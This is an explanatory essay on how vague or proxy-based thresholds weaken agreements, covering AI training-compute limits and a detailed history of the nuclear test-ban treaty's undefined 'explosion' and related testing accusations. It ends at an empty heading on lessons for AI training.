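# Unclear Capability Thresholds and How They Weaken AI Agreements

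## What a threshold in an agreement does, and how unclear wording weakens it

A threshold in a law or an agreement is the line at which a duty or a ban begins to apply. A speed limit is a threshold, and so is the figure of 45 million monthly users in the European Union's Digital Services Act, above which an online platform must assess the risks it creates for society. In recent years, thresholds for artificial intelligence have appeared in statutes, export rules, AI companies' safety policies and proposals for treaties between rival states. Most are meant to stop, slow or inspect the small part of AI work that could do great harm, and to leave the rest alone.

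If a threshold is unclear, parties can do much of what the drafters wanted to prevent and still claim to comply. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear test explosions but doesn't define "explosion", and governments still disagree about how small a nuclear reaction must be to be allowed. Drafters of AI agreements have a harder job, because the energy a nuclear reaction releases is a physical quantity, while no instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is.

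How much an unclear line matters depends on what happens when someone crosses it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators use limits on computing power only as an initial filter. Crossing the line triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine what the developer must do next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that computing power is too poor a guide to risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. When the line is only a filter, a badly placed one causes some unnecessary paperwork or lets a model go untested. In a treaty between rivals that bans everything above the line, the same error could give one side a lead, and both sides have a reason to look for it.

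### Why AI rules limit computing power

Danger can't be measured directly, so drafters base the rule on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. For AI, the proxy is usually training compute.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text or other data, which it takes in as tokens (words or fragments of words). All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller or more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an older one and gives it much of the older model's ability at lower cost.

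Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two numbers. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk".

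For pretraining, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the correction afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so 2 + 4 = 6.

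Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 23 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (23 × 10^12), or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a 10^25 threshold. With 24 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 1.01 × 10^25, just over. A developer who wanted the extra trillion tokens without the legal duties could cut the model to 69 billion parameters, a change users would be unlikely to notice, and bring the estimate down to 9.9 × 10^24.

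Regulators tolerate this because compute has practical advantages that are hard to find together in another measure. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that the company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. For a fixed training method, cutting compute also cuts capability, so a developer who stays under the threshold by using less compute gets a less capable model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and generates evidence before the model is complete.

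The link from compute to danger is much weaker because it depends on three imperfect correlations. More training compute tends to go with lower loss (the average error of a model's predictions of unseen text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

They also concede that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, but this did not worry them much, because compute was growing about fourfold a year and small differences in counting would soon matter little. That is reasonable for a developer whose next model will use four times as much compute anyway, but not for one aiming to land close to the threshold, since going from 23 to 24 trillion tokens changes the total by only four per cent.

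The main alternative is a capability threshold, a line defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that capability thresholds track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. But a capability threshold is harder to define exactly than a compute threshold. A developer also can't run the decisive tests until there is a model to test, and Heim and Koessler warn that a developer may be able to adjust a benchmark score without much change in what the model can do.

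### Three different faults

People who complain about vague thresholds often confuse three separate problems. A key term may have no definition. A well-defined proxy may stop tracking the danger it stands for. Or the threshold may be clear, but nobody can reliably measure whether a party has crossed it.

Undefined terms are easy to find in the AI diplomacy of 2026. In November Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described the agreement as covering "major" decisions and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Without definitions, each army can decide for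 itself which decisions are major and whether an officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in a minute is "involved".

Two months earlier, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to a White House account reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither term comes with a test that an engineer could apply to a particular system. Companies have signed equally loose wording. That autumn, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "robust internal controls" against hacking. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord. It would also be hard to show that a company had ignored it, because "robust" is undefined.

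A threshold can fail even when the agreement defines every term, because the number itself can be wrong. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep or break treaties, describes how members of the international whaling convention kept entirely to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high from the start. A compute threshold, which is a proxy for capability, can also start at a sensible level and become too high later, as developers find ways to get more capability out of each operation.

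*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several such ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Distillation lets a developer obtain a comparable model with much less compute. Fine-tuning typically takes under one per cent of the compute used in pretraining. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which uses compute when the model is run (inference) and adds nothing to the training total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, the 70-billion-parameter model that stopped at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with roughly 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

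Heim and Koessler answered this in 2024, writing that gains in efficiency are natural progress rather than evasion, that any shift would probably be gradual, and that regulators could update the number. Parts of that answer are now weaker. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), reinforcement learning has since made models much better at using extra inference, which makes pretraining relatively less important and lets smaller models match larger ones within limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute rules and found none that attaches any duty to inference. Updating the threshold is also complicated. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but lowering it would cover more small developers, and evidence that models near the threshold are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

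Arms controllers have worried about unreliable measurement longer than about any other fault. In 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union signed that year left underground tests out. Daley considers this problem in an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are training. A rival would learn from the same facts how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory organises its work. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to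 give assurance without revealing so much that it threatens the security of the inspected state.

### How an agreement wears away

Chayes and Chayes describe a "zone of ambiguity" around many treaty obligations, where it is hard to say what the treaty permits and what it forbids. Their Cold War examples, taken in order, show how this ambiguity can gradually weaken an agreement without anyone deciding to break it.

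An unclear threshold starts to weaken when each party interprets it privately. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in the reading that Congress insisted on, prohibited testing the "components" of such a system. The Defense Department therefore set up a legal unit to check each planned test against intricate internal rules. The unit regularly satisfied itself that the item under test could not work as a component, usually because of power limits or other design features that outsiders might be unable to observe. The rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes think the unit's lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union.

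Parties then move their activity towards the line. The same treaty allowed certain large radars only "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was arguable whether they were still on the periphery, and the United States did not react. The next one, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the lack of an American reaction had encouraged the Soviet Union to choose that site, though Chayes and Chayes report this as speculation. The United States also tested the limits, putting opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work despite a promise in another agreement not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification.

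Unclear wording leads to accusations that nobody can prove. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year. Chayes and Chayes judged every charge contestable except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. In their view, a detached observer could not readily have said who was right about the others. This doubt is particularly bad for honest parties because they have no way to clear themselves, and it can also protect a party that is cheating.

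In the last step, a government that believes its rival is exploiting the wording has a strong reason to adopt the looser reading itself, and officials who never liked the agreement gain an argument against it. Each party may end up complying with its own version of the text. There is less historical evidence for this step than for the earlier ones. Chayes and Chayes observe that both superpowers seem to have expected some probing, and the missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

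An agreement also weakens when its threshold is set on a proxy that stops tracking the capability it was meant to limit. All the parties can agree on the number and stay below it while one of them distils a strong model into a small one, or uses a lot of compute at inference, and gains an ability that the threshold was supposed to hold back. Its rival has no violation to allege. The rival can ask to renegotiate, which takes years, leave the agreement, or do the same thing itself, which is easiest.

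Where measurement is the weak point, accusations can cause trouble while both parties are still far below the threshold. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting it takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

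Unclear wording does not always weaken an agreement. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom violate treaties deliberately, and that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance to work. Clear wording does not guarantee success either, since some parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution missed their targets even though no party disputed what the protocol meant.

### Precise rules or broad standards

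Lawyers have long argued about whether to write a limit as a number or as a principle. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts ("do not exceed 55 miles an hour"), while a court decides the content of a standard ("do not drive at an unreasonable speed") afterwards, when it looks at what somebody did. Rules take more work to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards are harder to follow because every driver has to guess what the judge will decide. A rule is therefore better when the same situation comes up often, and a standard is better when it is rare or varied. Rules also cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. For example, the 10^25 threshold covers a large model that is harmless and misses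 a small one that is dangerous.

Kaplow assumes that someone will later give a standard its content. This is often untrue between states, because international tribunals can generally rule only if the parties consent. If two rivals sign a standard and give no one the authority to interpret it, each will interpret it for itself from the start. The United States responded to this problem during the Cold War by moving towards increasingly detailed arms agreements, from the two or three pages of the 1963 test ban to a strategic arms treaty that Chayes and Chayes compare in size to a telephone book. But detail also creates loopholes, as it does in a tax code, because a list of forbidden things implies that everything missing from it is allowed.

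New technology makes that drawback worse. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) reports an experiment in which 450 law students and practising lawyers wrote legal advice on whether an imaginary treaty limited a new kind of satellite. When the treaty text was specific and the satellite departed from earlier designs, they typically concluded that the treaty did not cover it. When the text was more general, they tended to apply the treaty, and it made little difference whether their client was a neutral registry or the government that had invented the satellite.

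Canfil's explanation depends on the difference between vague and general wording, which arguments about precision usually overlook. Vague wording, such as "excessive training," has no clear boundary, so it supports opposite readings equally well. General wording, such as "any computation used to improve a model," covers a broad category that can clearly include new things, even methods nobody has invented yet. His historical example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a text of about 350 words that condemns the use in war of "poisonous or other gases" and all analogous materials. Forty years later, the United States used new, stronger tear gases in Vietnam. It found few allies willing to defend its claim that the protocol permitted them, and it eventually gave up most battlefield use.

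The experiment tested lawyers' opinions on paper, and a government that sees a chance at a decisive advantage may not listen to its lawyers. A general ban on AI methods would still need a numerical threshold, or it would apply to every student project.

### The case for leaving it vague

Drafters sometimes leave a term open on purpose. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, and Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* traces it to Henry Kissinger's negotiations in the 1970s. The idea is that two sides who cannot agree on a precise text may both be able to sign a loose one, and each can gain something from it. Troitskiy, in *When is "Enough" Enough?*, argues that ambiguity can help parties close a deal, and includes the Iran nuclear agreement as one of his cases. Writing about weak agreements in general, Chayes and Chayes argue that a loose commitment that critics dismiss as the lowest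 common denominator may be the start of more serious attention to the problem.

The argument is strong for AI. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments pledged to help identify the thresholds at which risks from advanced AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", a pledge that appears in CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. Fewer governments might have signed if the text had specified a number of FLOP or deaths, and the scientific basis for any particular figure was poor.

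The case against leaving terms open concerns what happens after an agreement is signed. Brookings blames the practice for prolonging and finally dooming the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians, which put off the hardest questions for more than twenty years. An open term is in effect a promise to keep negotiating, so it is only about as useful as the arrangements for defining it later. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could eventually define "severe". Trump and Xi have agreed only to set up a channel for talking about AI safety, where the two governments could settle what "involved" means if both wanted to.

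## The nuclear test ban and the smallest chain reactions

Each party to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define "explosion". It has 188 signatories but is not in force, because 44 named states must first ratify it. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists nine that have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying (Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023), and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep to voluntary moratoria on testing.

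All five recognized nuclear-weapon states have said publicly that the test ban treaty allows no nuclear yield, however small. The United States has nevertheless accused Russia since 2019 of secret tests too small to detect from abroad, and in 2026 it accused China of a larger one. If unclear wording weakens an agreement over time, the effect should be visible in this treaty's thirty-year history.

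### How small a chain reaction can be

When a nucleus of plutonium or uranium splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions lead to ninety more, then eighty-one, and the chain dies out after about a thousand fissions in total. If k is exactly 1, the material is critical and the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. If k is above 1, the material is supercritical, and the number of fissions grows exponentially until the material heats up and flies apart.

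In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives squeeze nuclear material but k stays below 1. The United States ran 28 of these in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014 to study how plutonium behaves under pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). In a hydronuclear experiment, k reaches 1 or slightly more for a moment. The material may melt, but it doesn't blow up like a bomb. A full-yield test lets the chain reaction run as it would in a weapon. The yield, the energy released expressed as a weight of TNT, is usually thousands of tonnes.

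Some nuclei split even in a subcritical experiment, so "zero yield", the usual name for the American reading of the treaty, is a loose description. The State Department's wording is more exact. It says the treaty bans tests that produce "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", a phrase quoted by Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*. (Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty.)

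Suppose an experiment just crosses that line and releases as much nuclear energy as 0.1 gram of TNT. A gram of TNT counts by convention as 4,184 joules, so the release is about 418 joules, enough to warm 100 grams of water by one degree Celsius. A single fission releases roughly 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, which gives

418 ÷ (3.2 × 10^-11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^13 fissions

Thirteen trillion fissions consume about five billionths of a gram of plutonium.

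The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations around the world, many of which detect ground tremors. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that its operator, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), can assess the cause of an event with confidence only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, which is five billion times the 0.1-gram release. The network can still detect smaller events. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical study for the American government, estimated a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 90-tonne explosion in hard rock where seismic waves travel well, and a 10 per cent chance at 35 tonnes, the figure that matters more to a state trying to avoid detection.

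Better seismometers will not close a gap that large. The National Research Council judged that distant instruments would probably not detect a hydronuclear test inside a well-designed steel vessel. Even inspectors living at the site might struggle to tell such a test from a subcritical experiment.

A state can also cross the line by accident. If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions passes thirteen trillion after about 44 doublings, releasing as much energy as a tenth of a gram of TNT. Another 33 doublings raise the yield to a kiloton. The United States acknowledged 88 tests meant to show that a warhead would not go off in an accident. *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) reports that some of them exceeded the safety limit of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) by tens or hundreds of tonnes.

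### Tests that governments decided not to count

Governments were privately making exceptions for tiny chain reactions before any test ban treaty existed. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing. American scientists then found that some warheads already in production might produce a nuclear reaction if a fire or a fall set off their chemical explosive at one point. With ordinary tests suspended, the Los Alamos laboratory ran 35 hydronuclear experiments and Livermore ran 11, using less nuclear material than a real warhead holds. President Eisenhower ruled that these were not nuclear weapon tests. He had some reason to, because the nuclear energy released was limited to the equivalent of one pound of TNT, and the largest release was under a hundredth of a pound, or about five grams, according to the National Research Council.

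Sources disagree about whether the exception stayed within its purpose. Cochran and Paine, analysts at an environmental group that wanted hydronuclear tests banned, concluded from the Los Alamos record that at least one experiment appears to have helped develop a new battlefield warhead. The National Research Council says that scientists considered using the experiments for development, but the moratorium ended in 1961 before anyone pursued the idea.

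The Soviet exception was broader. Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, listed 85 hydronuclear experiments at the Semipalatinsk test site between 1958 and 1989 and kept them out of the official catalogue of nuclear tests. He classed any release below one tonne of TNT as a laboratory experiment. Soviet physicists used such experiments for weapons research as well as safety. American practice reserved the word "hydronuclear" for yields under 2 kilograms, while Russia's atomic ministry used it for yields up to 100 kilograms.

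### From five thresholds to zero

Negotiations on a complete test ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The five nuclear powers met privately to agree on a list of "activities not prohibited". *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) gives the fullest account of what each power wanted, and draws on Johnson's reporting from Geneva throughout the talks. The last column of the table below shows each figure divided by the American one.

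| State | Yield it wanted to keep, 1994–95 | Multiple of the American figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 1 |
| Britain | about 45 kg | 25 |
| Russia | up to 10 tonnes | about 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tonnes | about 56,000–167,000 |
| China | no threshold; perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on one | about 278,000 |

The Americans declared publicly that the ban "should not be a threshold treaty", but inside the government "zero" meant 1.8 kilograms, the figure from the warhead safety rule. Officials described this allowance as a margin for error.

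Each country's figure reflected what it could do without testing. France had not yet perfected the computer simulations it would need to keep its weapons reliable, so it wanted explosions large enough to supply the data. Cochran and Paine reported that China thought it was less able than its rivals to learn from very small tests, and so would want substantial ones if the treaty allowed any. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in their first year, complained that technically advanced countries give up an activity when they no longer need it and then ban it for everyone else.

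By mid-1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a 500-tonne threshold, and in June the American defence secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that the government was considering yields up to several hundred tons. China had just tested a bomb, and France announced that it would resume testing in the Pacific. The countries without nuclear weapons, which had just agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, felt cheated. Johnson thinks that many of them would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments a year earlier to get a treaty quickly, but that by then it was too late.

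The breakthrough came in August. The JASON group, a panel of senior American scientists, reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. Meanwhile, consumers around the world were boycotting French wine, and the White House was receiving thousands of letters. On 10 August France told the conference that it would accept a truly comprehensive ban, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September, China in March 1996 and Russia formally in May. The Russian ambassador surprised his colleagues by saying that Russia had always opposed thresholds.

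Negotiators had the treaty's wording before they agreed on what it meant. Australia proposed the phrase that became Article I in March 1995, adapting it from the 1963 test ban. Britain accepted it in April but insisted that it must not stop nuclear powers from looking after their weapons, which diplomats took as a reference to hydronuclear experiments. In September Britain still supported the same phrase, but now said that the treaty should permit no release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small".

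### Why the treaty has no definition

The usual defence of the omission is that negotiators feared a list of permitted and forbidden acts would create loopholes, as detailed texts tend to. A broad ban on "any other nuclear explosion" avoids such loopholes.

India's attempt to write a definition shows that the drafting problem was real. In June 1995 it proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by squeezing nuclear material with chemical explosives "or other means". That would have covered hydronuclear experiments, but also laser fusion research, in which powerful lasers compress tiny pellets of fuel and which India itself wanted to do. Australian, British and German diplomats ridiculed the text. The State Department reads the treaty as allowing laser fusion, research reactors, computer models and subcritical experiments, so a literal ban on releasing nuclear energy would have needed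 a list of exceptions.

More careful drafting could have made the threshold clearer. Cochran and Paine, whose work India had adapted, proposed wording that covered only deliberate compression by chemical explosives or propellants, which excluded lasers and reactors. But they put the words "exceeding X grams" in optional brackets, so governments could choose the number or delete the limit. Without a limit, the wording would have literally banned subcritical experiments on plutonium, because some nuclei split in those too. A definition based on k, such as "any self-sustaining chain reaction produced by explosive compression", would have avoided this problem and matches the State Department's current interpretation.

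The United States, Russia, Britain and France also had a less creditable motive for avoiding a definition in the first part of the talks, according to Johnson's history. Ambiguity would let them continue low-yield testing. China, which expected the more advanced powers to profit from any loophole, called for "strict, precise and clear-cut texts" and wanted the ban to cover every weapon test that "releases nuclear energy". It withdrew that wording in March 1996, partly because the others still resisted a definition and partly because everyone now seemed to agree on zero yield. The text remained ambiguous even though the ambiguity no longer served its original purpose.

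Critics say that the lack of an agreed definition lets each state interpret the treaty in its own way. In 2009 the Republican appointees to a congressional commission on nuclear strategy argued that Russia could therefore learn things from tiny tests that the United States denied itself. The commission's twelve members disagreed about ratification, but all agreed that Washington should seek clarification of what the treaty banned. The State Department responded in 2011 with a collection of public statements by leaders and negotiators, from which it concluded that all five powers understood the treaty to mean zero yield. It did not produce a definition written jointly by the five. According to the National Research Council, the legal meaning of "nuclear explosion" depends on negotiating history and mutual understanding.

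Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, makes the strongest case for that understanding. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified under oath in 1999 that Russia and the rest of the five had committed themselves to banning hydronuclear experiments. Russian officials told their parliament the same during ratification in 2000, and in 2017 a Russian deputy foreign minister wrote in a co-authored article that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield".

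Most of the public formulas, though, such as "whatever the yield" and "without any threshold", cover explosions of every size without defining what counts as an explosion. An official who believed, as Mikhailov did, that a release under one tonne is only a laboratory experiment could sincerely repeat these formulas. The parliamentary statements of 2000 are better evidence because, according to Kimball, they named hydronuclear experiments.

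### The accusations against Russia

In April 1999 Mikhailov said that Russia would conduct hydronuclear experiments at its test site, with "practically no release of nuclear energy". Schneider (2025) collects this and similar remarks in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who favours renewed American testing, also cites a 2000 book in which Russian weapons designers wrote that numerous hydrodynamic and hydronuclear experiments had taken place since 1994 on Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. According to a declassified CIA report, Mikhailov and other Russian officials thought such experiments were compatible with the treaty.

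These remarks show that influential Russians held a looser reading, which counts against the claim that nobody ever did. They are weaker evidence of what Russia did after signing in September 1996. The period the book describes begins before the signature, and the book's phrase covers hydrodynamic experiments, which involve no chain reaction. A retired Russian general quoted by Schneider dated one series of hydronuclear tests to 1994–95.

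The American government first formally accused Russia in May 2019, when Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia "probably" was not keeping to its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. Asked whether Russia had run such tests, he said only that it had the capability. Two weeks later the agency stated that Russia had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield", without giving dates, sizes or a level of confidence. In December 2015 a senior State Department official had told Congress that North Korea was the only country to have run a yield-producing test this century. Kimball suspected that new appointees were reading old intelligence differently.

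The State Department's yearly compliance reports continued to raise the charge under both parties. The 2020 report said that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", but also that the United States did not know "how many, if any" self-sustaining reactions Russia had produced in 2019. These statements are compatible only because "yield" is also loosely defined. The 2022 report, from the Biden administration, said more firmly that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the zero-yield standard, with the supporting evidence in a classified annex. The 2024 report returned to weaker language, saying that the United States was "concerned" about both Russia and China. Russia has denied the accusation since 2019.

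A reader outside the intelligence agencies cannot settle this. Two administrations with opposite views of arms control reached similar conclusions from the secret evidence, which makes those conclusions somewhat more credible. But the public record contains no date, place or measurement that an independent scientist could check, and for explosions equivalent to a few grams or kilograms of TNT, it may never contain one.

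### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". The order did not define what counted as a test. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department handles nuclear weapon tests and already carries them out in many ways. Some people who heard the announcement thought the president meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the tests under discussion were "system tests", which he called "non-critical explosions". Schneider considers that statement a retreat by officials who disliked the order, because Vice President Vance and the secretary of war had both talked about testing in ways that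 suggested something new.

Within days Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, reported the CIA's assessment that Russia and China had both conducted supercritical tests "in excess of the U.S. zero-yield standard". He described the standard as American, although the State Department had argued in 2011 that all five powers shared it.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, explained what "equal basis" meant. "Look no further than China or Russia for that standard," he said, according to SpaceWar, adding that the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage". The director of the Sandia weapons laboratory had also used the phrase "intolerable disadvantage" when he testified against the treaty in 1999. Yeaw gave no date for a test. Kimball reports that an internal planning document calls for carrying out the president's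 directive before the end of 2028, but by October 2026 the government had not said what kind of test it intended.

### The tremor at Lop Nur

The accusation against China was far more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. Yeaw later said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, and that it looked like a single explosion, not mining or an earthquake.

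The National Research Council's conversion formula gives a rough idea of the size. For an ordinary underground explosion in hard rock where waves travel well,

magnitude = 4.45 + log10(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of 10^-1.7 kilotons, or about 20 tonnes. For rock that carries seismic waves less well, the constant is 4.05 and the yield is about 50 tonnes. If China muffled the explosion, the true yield was larger.

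Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said that its network had recorded two events twelve seconds apart, both far too small for it to identify a cause. China called the accusation "outright lies". Its ambassador in Vienna said that the CTBTO had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), but the lack of such a detection cannot rule out a test of 20 tonnes. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026) quotes a study of satellite pictures by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found nothing conclusive either way. In October Kimball still described the available data as inconclusive.

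The missing definition is irrelevant to this case. Twenty tonnes is twenty times the limit below which Mikhailov refused to count a test, and no government now claims that the treaty allows a test that large. China says that there was no nuclear test, and has not argued that the event was too small to count.

### How much of the harm came from the wording

The Lop Nur dispute comes from weak verification and from the treaty not being in force. If it were in force, a party could demand a short-notice inspection, and the CTBTO has people who know how to carry one out. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with Floyd, covers a November 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia that involved about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Nobody can send such a team to Lop Nur without China's agreement. The United States also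 waited more than five years to make its accusation in public, and physical evidence fades. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American scientists have since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a muffled test looks like. Better recognition of that signal would help with the next suspicious tremor, however Article I is interpreted.

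The treaty's unclear wording has done some damage in Russia's case. An explicit ban on any self-sustaining chain reaction would have made it much harder for Mikhailov to say publicly that hydronuclear experiments were allowed. But it would not have revealed what happens inside a steel vessel on Novaya Zemlya, because foreign seismometers would have recorded the same thing whether Russia complied or cheated.

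The wording may also have helped keep the treaty from entering into force. Senator Richard Shelby raised Mikhailov's statements during the Senate hearings of October 1999. A few days later the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed for approval. The missing definition is unlikely to explain a defeat of that size. The Sandia director, for instance, argued that rivals could test up to the limit of detection while the United States kept to zero, and a definition would not have resolved that objection.

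Suspicion has also hurt the moratorium politically. The Cold War cases offered little evidence that a government would respond by adopting the standard it suspected its rival of using. Yeaw came close to announcing that step with the phrase "look no further." But the United States had not carried out an explosive test by October 2026, and officials who never liked the treaty had other reasons to want one.

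Even so, the tests that the treaty was mainly about have nearly disappeared. The five recognised nuclear powers carried out 2,045 tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year, according to totals cited by the Congressional Research Service. Since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, the only confirmed nuclear tests have been North Korea's six, and the monitoring network detected every one. None of those three countries has signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since signing. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, as the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason to test. Still, states that had tested for decades have held back for thirty years, while the treaty has had a gap in its central definition, no inspections and no legal force.

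One reason is that states have little to gain from the smallest tests. The National Research Council could find no significant advantage in testing below one tonne. It thought that such tests might help Russia to maintain or modernise its weapons, but probably not to develop new strategic ones. Schneider disagrees and cites an earlier study, from 2002, in which the academy accepted that Russia could develop a very small battlefield weapon using only hydronuclear tests. Even on his evidence, states would gain more from larger tests. He quotes a former head of Los Alamos as saying that adequate tests of most new designs need one to ten kilotons. The monitoring network would usually detect an unmuffled explosion of that size, though Schneider believes that a determined state could hide one.

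The remaining problem has a technical solution that needs no new treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other place radiation detectors at their subcritical experiments. Detectors that count neutrons can show whether a chain reaction sustained itself. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for talks on ways to detect tests "of any yield". Kimball wants such measures adopted before the treaty enters into force. If Russia is being honest about its experiments, these measures would support its case better than another declaration.

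### What carries over to AI training

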